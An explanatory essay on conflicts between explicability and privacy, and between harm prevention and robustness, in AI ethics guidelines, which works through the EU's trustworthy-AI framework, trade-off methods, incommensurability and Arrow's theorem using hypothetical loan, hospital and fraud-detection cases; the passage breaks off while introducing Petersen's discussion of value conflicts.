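# Trade-offs between explicability and privacy, and between harm prevention and robustness, in AI systems

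## What explicability, privacy, harm prevention and robustness require

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) set out what those who build and use AI systems owe to the people affected by them. Explicability is the principle that a system's purpose, workings and decisions should be open and explainable to the people they affect. Privacy is the protection of information about people, variously understood as keeping that information secret, giving people control over it, or letting it flow only in ways appropriate to the context. Harm prevention is the principle that AI systems should neither cause nor worsen harm to people. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, changed conditions and deliberate attacks.

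Developers cannot always fully satisfy the requirements of explicability, privacy, harm prevention and robustness together. An explanation of a decision can disclose facts about the people whose records shaped it, and a measure that protects a system against attackers can hurt people who are not attackers. A trade-off means accepting less of one thing that matters to get more of another. Some writers on AI ethics would settle each conflict according to its context. Others distrust trade-offs because they hide conflicts of value, or would rather redesign the system to reduce the conflict. These writers mostly share a vocabulary, much of which comes from medical ethics.

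### Four principles from medicine and a fifth for AI

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's own choices) and justice (treat people fairly). Bioethicists usually regard these as prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them in a particular case. For example, a doctor may act rightly by breaking a confidence to protect a third person from violence, but still has a prima facie duty of confidentiality in the next case.

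The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European project that examined in 2018 whether the same four principles would work for AI. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) collected 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. They found that the four medical principles covered most of the 47 surprisingly well. They argued that bioethics resembles digital ethics more closely than any other branch of applied ethics does, because it too deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

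All six documents called for people to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, under names such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability. This demand did not fit the other four principles, so Floridi and his co-authors added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They did so partly out of concern about power, because a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that are changing the lives of nearly everyone else, and at best only the most expert observers can see how those technologies work.

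They also gave explicability a supporting role, because people have to understand what a system does to know whether it does good or harm. A person deciding whether to hand a choice over to a machine needs some idea of how it would act, and holding its makers responsible for a bad outcome requires some understanding of why that outcome occurred. A developer who withholds an explanation, even to protect privacy or security, therefore makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the system is harming people.

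It remained unclear how binding the new principle was. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) points out that one could read it as a requirement without exceptions, as a recommendation, or as a ban on inexplicable systems in certain settings. Cheon proposes treating it like the four older principles, as a prima facie duty to make machine-learning systems explicable wherever their use is morally significant. If explicability allowed no exceptions, nobody could weigh it against privacy, and a developer who could not explain a decision without exposing someone's private information would have to drop the system.

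Floridi and colleagues placed privacy under non-maleficence instead of making it a separate principle, although five of the six documents listed it separately and the sixth, from the engineering body IEEE, included it among human rights. All six linked privacy to people's access to, and control over, the use of their data. The committee also placed the documents' warnings about misuse and calls for secure operation under non-maleficence. It found the documents unclear about whether developers or the technology itself should refrain from doing harm, and whether that harm was accidental or deliberate, and concluded that non-maleficence covers all of these cases.

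### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethical guidance that practitioners could use. Its 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society bodies. Six months later, the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five principles, crediting Floridi's project for the set and Beauchamp and Childress for the original four. A public consultation drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April 2019.

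The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Compared with an earlier list, beneficence was dropped, "non-maleficence" became "prevention of harm", and "justice" became "fairness". *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an account by the expert group's coordinator, lists the inclusion of beneficence among the points that members disputed most, and says that disagreements on such points often did not follow the interests that members represented.

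Principles at this level of generality give an engineer little to work with, so the group derived seven requirements from them. Three bear directly on the conflicts at issue here:

- Technical robustness and safety covers resilience to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.
- Privacy and data governance covers respect for privacy, the quality and integrity of data, and rules about who may have access to it.
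- Transparency, the practical counterpart of explicability, covers traceability (records that let someone reconstruct how a decision came about), explanations, and open communication about what the system can and cannot do.

The other four requirements are human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. A list of questions for developers follows the requirements. Organisations tried it out during 2019, and the group reissued it as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

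Following the Guidelines is voluntary. All 52 members signed the document as a whole and none used the right to write a dissenting opinion, but a note on the first page says that not every member endorses every statement. The Guidelines have remained in use longer than most such texts because European lawmakers drew on them. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, opens with recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Recital 27 recalls all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Recital 7, as published on the European Commission's site, adds that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account.

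### Privacy and robustness as ways of preventing harm

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence tied both privacy and robustness to the prevention of harm in its Guidelines. Its draft had already made the link with privacy explicit. Under "do no harm", the group wrote that AI systems should by design protect people's dignity, integrity, liberty, privacy, safety and security. Harm could be physical, psychological, financial or social, and some harms specific to AI could come from how organisations collect, store and use data about individuals. A leak of medical records, for example, harms patients without injuring them physically.

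Robustness was also justified as a way to prevent harm. The group made it one of three components of trustworthy AI, beside lawfulness and ethics, because systems can do unintended harm even when everyone involved means well. According to the European Commission's summary of the requirement, unintentional harm can be minimized only if systems are resilient, secure, accurate and reliable, with a plan for failures. Recital 75 of the AI Act, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, similarly describes robustness as resilience against "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may arise from a system's own limitations or from its surroundings, and gives as an example technical means of interrupting the system safely.

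This derivation helps explain the conflict between explicability and privacy. The demand for transparency comes from one principle and the demand for privacy from another, and two principles sometimes conflict. A conflict between harm prevention and robustness seems odd by comparison, because developers are supposed to make systems robust in order to prevent harm. On the face of it, then, harm prevention can't be a reason against making a system more robust. Anyone who holds that the two conflict needs to explain either how a means can work against the end that justifies it or what robustness is for besides preventing harm. The Guidelines contain neither explanation.

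### What the Guidelines offer when principles conflict

The expert group knew from the start that its principles could conflict. It wrote in its draft that "transparency can open the door to misuse" and that finding and correcting bias may conflict with privacy protections, presumably because developers need to know who belongs to a minority to check how a system treats it. For tensions between individual and societal points of view, the group conceded that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs". It suggested going back to the rights in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and having an ethics expert accompany the design and use of the system.

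According to Smuha, commenters asked for guidance on situations in which applying several principles at once creates tensions, and the group responded by adding a passage on trade-offs. The Guidelines that the European Commission published offer "no fixed solution" to these tensions. They do not rank the four principles or give a formula for weighing one against another. They address trade-offs under the requirement of accountability, which includes a duty to document them.

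The group was more specific about explicability, saying that how much of it people need depends on the context and on how severe the consequences are if the system's output is wrong. The draft had drawn a similar contrast between a system that recommends songs and one that recommends a critical medical treatment. A listener can skip a bad song and has little need to know why the system chose it, while a patient has a far stronger claim to an explanation. So a developer who provides less explicability in a low-stakes setting is not necessarily making a trade-off, because the principle may not require more there.

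The group also held that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, and the principles that go with them are absolute and may not be weighed against other considerations. There may also be cases in which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, and then the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". This wording leaves room for the same organisation to come back with a different design.

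A developer can learn from the Guidelines when to stop, but they offer little help before that point. The passage on absolute rights gives neither privacy nor explicability as an example, so when the two conflict and dignity is not at stake, somebody has to judge how much of each to give up, and the Guidelines provide no weights for doing so.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The developers trained it on the bank's records of past borrowers, which show their income, debts and payment history, and whether they repaid. For each new applicant, the system estimates the chance of repayment, and the bank turns down anyone whose estimate falls below a threshold. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 and has missed two payments in the past year. The applicant's estimate falls slightly below the threshold, so the bank refuses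 the loan, and the applicant asks why.

Without an explanation, the applicant can neither contest the refusal nor learn what to change before trying again. The bank may hold a wrong figure for the debt, or the system may penalise something that has no bearing on repayment. The applicant's claim to an explanation is strong under the Guidelines' test of context and severity, because a mistaken refusal can lead to the loss of a home or a business. Cheon, who also uses loan applications as an example, distinguishes the developers who build such a system, the bank officers who use it to make decisions and the applicants affected by those decisions. Cheon assigns the duty to make the system explicable to everyone who takes part in designing, building or using it.

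The bank's explanations matter to people other than the applicant. The past borrowers gave the bank their details to get loans of their own, and most of them probably never expected those details to influence a stranger's refusal. If an explanation contains traces of their records, the bank meets its obligation to the applicant partly by giving up the borrowers' privacy. Fraudsters also want to know the system's rules, so that they can put together applications that pass, take the money and disappear. The bank cannot keep its explanations from them by answering only honest applicants, because a fraudster can apply, be refused and ask for an explanation just as an honest applicant would.

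The bank's developers can choose between different kinds of explanation. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input counted towards the decision. For the refused applicant, it might show that existing debt counted most heavily against the loan, missed payments somewhat less, and income slightly in favour.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan with a debt of €12,000 would have got it with a debt of €9,000. The applicant can act on this, but it doesn't show how the system weighs other factors.

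The past borrowers are worried about *membership inference*, which means working out whether a given person's record was used to train a model. A model's predictions are often more confident for records in its training data than for new ones, so an attacker who already has someone's details can submit them and check whether the prediction is unusually confident. In the bank's case, a positive result reveals that the person once borrowed there.

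*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a system reveals. If the bank trained its system once with a particular borrower's record and once without it, every possible result would have to be nearly as likely in both cases. The developers decide in advance how much the likelihoods may differ. They usually stay within this limit by adding random noise during training. A stricter limit requires more noise, which tends to make the system less accurate.

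The developers might defend against the fraudsters with *adversarial training*, which is training a model on inputs altered to fool it so that it resists such inputs later. They could take applications that the system rightly refuses, adjust small details until it wrongly approves them, and then train it to refuse the altered versions.

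## The case for settling each conflict in its context

The High-Level Expert Group did not rank or weight the principles, so the bank's developers have to judge for themselves how much to tell the refused applicant. Some writers on AI ethics think no group could have done much better. They argue that no single ranking of explicability, privacy and the other principles would suit every system, because the people affected and what they stand to lose differ from one system to the next. They want developers to work through each conflict methodically, in the setting where it arises.

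### Principles and their tensions

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argue that principles can guide action only once people face the conflicts between them. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be "for the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. A promise not to develop technology for autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold a company to, but it applies to one sector and has many opponents. People can also agree on a word but want different things. For instance, individualist cultures may give personal privacy more weight than collectivist ones.

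Strict principles can give bad results in particular cases. A UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors, although their results may not be fully explainable. If such an algorithm were reliable enough, all its users might agree that it was worth having anyway. The committee's rule would forbid it, and doctors would miss diagnoses that the algorithm would have made.

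Some bioethicists had already proposed dropping principles and looking only at the details of each case, while Beauchamp and Childress kept their principles but accepted that doctors also need to know how to apply and balance them. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest studying tensions that recur across many cases. When Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital worked together on diagnosing acute kidney injury early, they had to reconcile that aim with the privacy of patients' data. Other hospitals will face the same conflict, so a good solution in one place can inform standards elsewhere.

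The same researchers set out different kinds of conflict in a longer report, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (2019). One of their examples is privacy against transparency: respect for privacy can make it hard to say enough about an algorithm or its training data. They distinguish three situations:

- In a *true dilemma*, the values themselves conflict, and no practical solution can remove the conflict. Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, cannot both bury her brother and obey the king.
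- In a *dilemma in practice*, people can't have both things with the technology, time and money they have now, but might be able to later.
- In a *false dilemma*, a better option already exists. A company might insist that it has to sacrifice privacy without ever having studied other ways to reach its goal.

A bank that says it cannot explain loan refusals without exposing past borrowers could be in any of these situations. If its developers have tried only one kind of explanation, the dilemma may well be false. If every method they know reveals too much about past borrowers, they can accept a trade-off now, or delay the system and fund research. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that this is a choice between short-term and long-term benefits, and that an organisation can do some of each.

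For true dilemmas, and for practical ones that cannot wait, somebody has to decide which value gives way. Economists would usually use cost-benefit analysis, which measures every gain and loss on one scale. Whittlestone and colleagues would use it only as one input, partly because they worry that weighing can hide disagreement about values, a concern that critics of trade-offs take much further. They also want public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens discuss a controversy with help from experts and moderators. They expect the results to be imperfect but publicly defensible.

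### How the demands affect one another

Developers can only settle a conflict they have noticed, so Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, searched the technical literature for interactions between six properties common in ethical guidelines, and they describe ten. They split the European Guidelines' concept of transparency into two parts. They use "explainability" for an account of how a system gets from an input to an output, and "transparency" for disclosure of facts such as the type of algorithm and the training data.

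| Properties | How they interact |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Training against attacks can raise accuracy when data are scarce, but tends to lower it when data are plentiful |
| Accuracy and fairness | Fairness measures usually lower overall accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Differential privacy usually costs a little accuracy overall, but can cost under-represented groups much more |
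| Accuracy and explainability | Models that people can easily interpret may be less accurate |
| Fairness and robustness | Defences against attack can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, though some defences for text systems make them fairer |
| Fairness and privacy | Differential privacy tends to reduce fairness, but specially built models can limit the loss |
| Fairness and transparency | Disclosure can expose unfair treatment, but can also help people exploit the system |
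| Privacy and robustness | Both help to prevent misuse, and one method can provide both |
| Transparency and explainability | Work on explaining a system also produces information that its developers can disclose |
| Transparency, privacy and robustness | Published details can help outsiders identify people in the data or attack the system |

Several of these interactions change direction depending on the circumstances. A model with little training data tends to pick up quirks of its examples, and training it to resist attacks can correct for that. When data is plentiful, the correction is unnecessary, so the same defence mostly reduces accuracy. A developer therefore has to look at the data to know whether robustness and accuracy conflict.

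Secrecy is also less useful to a developer than it might seem. An opaque system is harder for an attacker to study, but security specialists have long mocked relying on this as "security through obscurity". Sanderson and colleagues suggest disclosing some details to trusted parties, and more to those the developer trusts more.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper examines fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (estimating how sure a system is of its output). For every pair of these properties, Cresswell found examples in which a method for improving one damaged the other. This includes privacy and robustness, which the 2023 catalogue by Sanderson and colleagues lists as mutually supportive. Cresswell cites a test by Song and colleagues in which six common defences against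 adversarial inputs all made membership inference more successful. The two findings are compatible because Sanderson and colleagues had in mind methods designed to provide privacy and robustness together, while the six defences were designed for robustness alone.

Cresswell concludes that researchers should assess all the relevant properties together instead of improving one or two in isolation, because a later fix can undo an earlier one. The survey is good evidence that harmful interactions are easy to find. It is weaker evidence of how large they usually are, since Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and left out helpful ones.

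Cresswell recommends that, before development begins, organisations list the properties that matter for the application and work with the system's users and the people it will affect to rank them. They should then choose a measure for each property, automate the tests where possible, and look up known interactions before adding any new technique. After each change, they should test every property, estimate how likely and how severe any damage is, and use the agreed ranking to settle compromises. For example, a bank that added noise to protect past borrowers' privacy would check whether its explanations still described the model correctly and whether the model now misjudged young applicants more often.

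Ranking properties in advance stops a team from choosing its priorities afterwards to fit the system it has built. But the team must then rank them before it knows what it would have to give up for each one. Cresswell's advice leaves some room for this, since a small loss in a highly ranked property may be worth a large gain elsewhere.

Cresswell asks researchers to build benchmarks that test many properties at once, and to found journals and workshops with enough space for such work. They should also study how human oversight can help when properties conflict, and explain technical guarantees in plain language. Cresswell wants theorists to prove which combinations of properties are impossible, and others to keep a searchable register of known interactions. Cresswell grants that accuracy is important but argues that even the most accurate model may never be used if it doesn't comply with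 privacy and fairness laws. This is a reply to the possible objection that all these properties reduce accuracy, and that nobody benefits from an inaccurate system.

### Five ways of making a trade-off

Developers who find a conflict still need a way to settle it. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five approaches.

The crudest approach is to let one property dominate, perhaps because it is the cheapest to provide or because a regulator asks for it. A bank might decide that security always comes first and refuse every request for an explanation. This takes little effort, but it lets the bank avoid examining what applicants lose. Sanderson and colleagues associate this approach with "ethics washing", in which an organisation does just enough to look ethical.

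A second approach starts from something the organisation wants to prevent. Suppose a bank wants to keep impostors out of customers' accounts. It could ask customers for images of their faces, which would make impersonation harder but intrude on their privacy, and then add safeguards to protect the images. But the developers may overlook or misjudge a risk, and the safeguards may not make up for the intrusion. The approach also tends to leave ethics until the design is mostly complete.

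Engineers can instead map their options in a diagram at the design stage. In an illustration for the same login system, Sanderson and colleagues compare two types of model and two types of data. A deep neural network raises accuracy by 5% over an older statistical model but is harder to explain. Adding face images to voice recordings raises accuracy by 10% but uses more personal information. The diagram lets the bank compare these trade-offs, though it gets hard to read as the number of options grows.

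The fourth approach is to score each option. Developers rate it on each characteristic they care about, multiply the ratings by weights that add up to one, and add the results. Suppose the bank rates a detailed explanation 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for privacy, and a brief explanation 0.7 for both. With equal weights, the brief explanation wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the bank gives usefulness a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3, the detailed explanation wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the result depends on the weights, which the bank has to choose by some other means.

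The last approach comes from medical ethics. Developers first spell out what each principle requires in their own setting. If principles still conflict, they may override one of them only on six conditions, which Sanderson and colleagues take from Beauchamp and Childress:

1. They can give a stronger justification for the principle they favour than for the one they override.
2. Overriding it has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
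3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. They infringe the principle no more than the purpose requires.
5. They minimise the bad effects of infringing it.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

These conditions rule out many choices, including the bank's refusal to give any explanations. That refusal would fail the fourth condition, since the bank could keep its fraud rules secret and still tell applicants that their debts were too high. But two careful teams could satisfy all six conditions and still disagree, as Sanderson and colleagues concede. One team might try to maximize the total benefit, and the other the benefit to whoever is worst off. In medicine, shared goals, a long professional history and ways of holding doctors to account narrow such differences, but AI developers have much less of all three.

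Sanderson and colleagues don't think any of the five methods will suit every organisation, so they combine them in a framework with three parts. Developers identify likely tensions at the start of the design, weigh the properties using one or more of the methods, and then justify and document their decisions. With this documentation, others can hold the developers to account and the next team can learn from their decisions.

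### The procedure in the European Guidelines

PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from a European research project on the ethics and law of information technology, restates a similar procedure from the European Guidelines. Developers identify the interests and values that the system affects. Where these conflict, they openly acknowledge the trade-off and assess the risk it poses to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. If they find an ethically acceptable option, they explain and document their choice. If not, they stop. Whoever made the decision remains accountable for it and must keep reviewing it in case the system needs changes.

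The Guidelines expect developers to handle trade-offs "within the state of the art", so a developer who relies on an outdated method can hardly call the resulting conflict unavoidable. An adjacent passage on redress asks for accessible remedies when a system harms people unjustly, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.

*Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the trial version of the Guidelines' checklist, in which the expert group asked developers whether they had a mechanism for identifying the interests at stake, how they decided on trade-offs, and whether they had documented the decision. An organisation could answer all these questions properly and still have chosen badly, but the documents would at least let an auditor see whose interests it had considered.

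Trainers still teach from the later version of the checklist. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions for engineers, policymakers and members of research ethics committees. One example is an audit log, a record of what a system did and when, which improves accountability but creates a privacy risk. Participants first look for measures that serve several requirements at once, then must justify any trade-off that remains. In the 90-minute practical exercise, though, groups get to these tensions only if time remains after identifying the issues and choosing measures.

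### One procedure, three answers

The Guidelines' procedure gives different results for the refused loan and for two other hypothetical cases. In one, a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease so that doctors can predict how the disease will progress in new patients. In the other, a bank uses a fraud detector to block suspicious card payments and freeze accounts. Four facts explain most of the differences between the results.

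| | Refused loan | Rare-disease model | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes for the person affected | Possible loss of a home or business | Wrong or late treatment | From a brief delay to losing access to all their money |
| Size of the training group | 200,000 past borrowers | 150 patients | 2 million customers |
| Likely attackers | Some dishonest applicants | Few, while the model stays inside the hospital | Professional fraudsters, all the time |
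| Means of appeal | Review by a loan officer | Further tests or a second opinion | A phone call for a payment, a slow review for an account |

In the loan case, the applicant, the past borrowers and the bank all have interests at stake. A mistake could badly hurt the applicant, so the bank needs a strong reason to withhold an explanation, and it doesn't have one. One record among 200,000 will usually have little influence on the model, and someone who did identify a borrower would learn only that this person once had a loan. Dishonest applicants who learned that debt counts heavily might understate theirs, but they couldn't gain much because the bank checks debts against outside records. The bank should therefore tell the applicant which factors counted most and offer a review by a loan officer. It can also limit how many explanations one person may request, which hardly affects honest applicants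 and slows down anyone trying to reconstruct the model.

If the bank had trained the system on 300 borrowers from one small town, the privacy risk would be greater. The bank might then give its reasons in more general terms and rely more on the loan officer, who can look at the whole file without sharing any of it.

The hospital's 150 patients have much more to lose, because anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Differential privacy is the obvious protection, but it can do harm in a setting like this. Before adding noise, the usual method limits how much any one record can change the model. Cresswell explains that this limit most affects records from small or hard-to-predict groups, which would normally change the model most because it makes its largest errors on them. If 12 of the 150 patients are children, the hospital could end up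 with a model that protects their records but gives a wrong result for the next child who comes in.

Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a health department has to decide how interpretable medical algorithms must be. They point out that losing accuracy matters more where a wrong diagnosis could threaten someone's life, and that the need for an explanation depends partly on whether doctors can test an algorithm's reliability in other ways. On that reasoning, the hospital should put accuracy first and protect the 150 patients by controlling access. It can keep the model on its own computers, add little or no noise, and give detailed explanations to the treating doctors, who already have a duty of confidentiality and can tell each new patient what matters for their care.

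The hospital would have to decide differently if it wanted to put the model online, because strangers could then query it as often as they liked and the 150 patients would need much stronger protection. If the noise added to protect them made predictions for children unreliable, the hospital could restrict the online version to adults. If predictions for adults were also unreliable, it should keep the model in-house.

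The bank has little reason to worry about the privacy of the fraud detector's training data, because learning that someone is among the 2 million people in it reveals only that they are a customer. Fraudsters are a much bigger problem. They would test any explanation against the system and change their behaviour within days, and other customers would lose money. When a developer can't be open with the public, Sanderson and colleagues suggest opening the system to a trusted auditor. The auditor could check whether the detector flags some groups of customers unfairly, without publishing its rules.

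How much the bank should explain to a customer depends on what the detector has done. When it blocks a payment, the bank can message the customer to ask them to confirm the purchase by phone. The customer loses a few minutes and has little need to know what made the payment look suspicious. When the bank freezes an account, the customer may be unable to pay rent or buy food, so a slow review is not an adequate remedy. The bank must then either give the customer enough of its reasons to respond to them or provide a quick review by someone independent who can see all of them. If it can do neither, it should stop the detector from freezing accounts automatically, but it may still use the same model to block payments.

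## The objection that trade-offs hide value conflicts

All three of those answers depend on comparing unlike things. The bank should accept a small risk to past borrowers for the sake of a refused applicant, and it may keep some customers uninformed to protect others from fraud. Critics of trade-offs distrust such comparisons, even careful ones. They suspect that talk of balancing makes a *value conflict*, in which no available option is best for every value at stake, look like a problem with a technical solution.

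Part of this distrust concerns the principles themselves. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published lists of principles or values for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the apparent agreement among these lists hides deep political and moral disagreement, because words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several conflicting meanings.

The objection to trade-offs combines four complaints, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. First, weighing values assumes a common scale, which may not exist. Second, the people who set the weights are rarely the ones who lose out. Third, an easily measured number can replace the value it was meant to track. Fourth, once a developer has called a choice "balanced", it is easy to forget what the developer still owes the people who lost out.

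### How much depends on the weight

Suppose the bank uses weighted scores to choose between two designs for its explanations. Design A gives each refused applicant a full feature attribution and several counterfactuals, while design B names only the main factors. On a scale from 0 to 10, the developers give A 9 for explanation and 3 for privacy, and they give B 5 and 6. If *w* is the weight of explanation and 1 − *w* the weight of privacy, the totals are:

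- Design A: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*
- Design B: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*

A wins if *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43, and B wins if it is smaller. With equal weights, A wins by 6.0 to 5.5. A offers four more points of explanation and B offers three more points of privacy, so A wins if a point of explanation is worth more than three quarters of a point of privacy. The scores don't determine whether it is, so developers who agree on every score can still disagree about which design to release. Their whole moral disagreement is then about whether *w* should be above or below 3/7.

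Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the developers drew the scales. Suppose a colleague marks privacy out of 20 instead of 10, so that A gets 6 and B gets 12. The designs haven't changed, but with equal weights B now wins by 8.5 to 7.5. If the team went back to marking both out of 10, it would be assuming that the distance from no privacy to perfect privacy matters as much as the distance from no explanation to a perfect one, which is also a moral judgement.

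Engineers routinely use weights like these. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how the planner in a self-driving car chooses a path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the final weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how much risk each person on the road should bear.

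Researchers who modelled the allocation of donated livers in the United States were more cautious. They simulated hundreds of possible rules and separately recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far the organs travelled. They could dismiss any rule that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, without weighing the measures against each other. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. The bank's developers could likewise drop a design that scored 4 and 3, since B beats it on both, but they would still have to choose between A and B.

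### Values without a common scale

Values are *incommensurable* if they cannot be measured on one common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that no common measure exists for ranking basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy. Mittelstadt expects developers who put principles into practice to encounter incommensurable norms and face dilemmas that the principles cannot resolve. If explanation and privacy are incommensurable, the bank's *w* has no correct value.

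Two designs may not be equally good even if neither seems better. A defender of weights might disagree, answering that people can compare any two designs as better, worse or equal. Wang illustrates a philosophers' test for equality with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. If the two had been equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as the chance to contribute a little more to the fight, would have settled the matter. Presumably it would not have, so the options were not equal either. Wang calls this a *hard choice*.

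Suppose the bank's ethics committee is torn between A and B, and the developers then raise A's privacy score from 3 to 3.1. If the committee is still just as torn, no total score can represent its judgement, because any improvement to A would break a tie between the totals. Wang argues that, for the same reason, an AI agent that picks whichever option has the highest total cannot recognise a hard choice. Either one total is higher or the two are equal, and in both cases the agent carries on as it would with an easy choice.

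Some philosophers hold that such choices seem hard only because we don't know enough, and that there is a correct weight a wiser committee would find. Wang and most philosophers who work on the subject disagree, because the student's choice would have stayed hard even if he had known exactly what each option would lead to.

Still, a choice between two values that differ in kind is not always hard. For this reason, Wang applies the term "incommensurable" to pairs of options. If the bank could explain 10,000 refusals with only a one-in-a-billion chance of exposing one borrower, hardly anyone would hesitate to do so, even without a common unit for measuring explanation and privacy.

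Refusing to weigh the values is also a choice, because the bank keeps sending its current letter while it hesitates between A and B. That letter may give no reasons at all, and the applicants bear the consequences. According to *The Specification Trap*, a system that has to act must pick one of the options that no other option beats outright. It can use an implicit weighting or an arbitrary tie-break, or it can ask a human every time, which is impractical when there are many decisions.

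The bank could also set a minimum score for each value. If every design must score at least 4 for privacy, the bank must reject A, however good its explanations are. This suits cases where the bank has an obligation to the borrowers. Similarly, most people wouldn't name a price for betraying a friend, and would think less of a friendship in which someone did. But someone still has to choose the minimums, and several designs may meet them, or none.

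The complaint about scales therefore refutes the claim that a weighted total measures how good a design is. The bank may still be able to choose reasonably between explanation and privacy, because people make reasoned choices between unlike things without measuring them.

### Arrow's theorem and design criteria

The bank might hope to avoid scores altogether and simply rank its designs by each value. Suppose it adds a third design, C, and takes robustness into account as well:

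| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A | B | C |
| Privacy | B | C | A |
| Robustness | C | A | B |

Design A beats design B on explanation and robustness, B beats C on explanation and privacy, and C beats A on privacy and robustness. If a bank prefers whichever design wins on most of these three values, its ranking is circular, and whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines which design it chooses. If the developers first compare A with B and then compare the winner with C, they choose C. If they start with B and C, they choose A, and if they start with A and C, they choose B.

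Giving points for each rank doesn't help much. With two points for first place and one for second, every design gets three points, so they all tie. If the bank then drops C, A beats B on two of the three values. Removing C changes how A compares with B, even though neither design has changed.

Any other rule that uses only rankings will go wrong somewhere too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for voting in 1950, and the same proof works with values in the place of voters. If there are at least two values and three options, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

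- It puts all the options in order, without circles.
- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every value favours one option over another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two options does not depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value always gets its way.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for design. *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design*, a Carnegie Mellon University project page, describes a broad debate in which some apply the theorem to every problem with several criteria or decision-makers. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013) argue in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* that the two sides should separate combining preferences from combining performances. The difference matters because a preference may be only a ranking, while engineers can often measure performance.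 For example, the share of past borrowers whom an attacker can identify is a number with a true zero.

Arrow assumed that only rankings are available, and a bank with more information can avoid his theorem's conclusion. One way is to measure each value on a scale with a true zero, so that one design can be called twice as private as another. Another is to find a common unit, so that a one-point gain in explanation offsets a specific loss of privacy. The weights for designs A and B presuppose such a unit.

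The bank could also choose without weights if it can at least judge that a 3 for privacy is worse than a 5 for explanation. It can then pick the design whose lowest score is highest, which is B, with a lowest score of 5 against 3 for A. But this rule can give odd results. It would favour B over a design that scored 4.9 for explanation and 10 for privacy.

Setting minimum scores also avoids Arrow's theorem, because it only sorts designs into acceptable and unacceptable, without ranking them all. The theorem also doesn't rule out good answers in particular cases. If A came first on all three values, the bank could choose it without weighing one value against another. But if a developer claims to have combined conflicting rankings into one order by a neutral method that works for every case, critics can reasonably ask which of Arrow's conditions the method breaks, or where the extra comparison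 between values came from.

### Accepting the conflict, ranking the values or reducing them to one

*Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (Petersen, 2021) discusses what decision-makers should do when a value conflict remains. In its main example, a judge uses an algorithm to predict whether an offender will reoffend. The algorithm is more accurate than judges working alone, but the company that sells it keeps the inputs secret, and nobody offers an equally accurate open algorithm.

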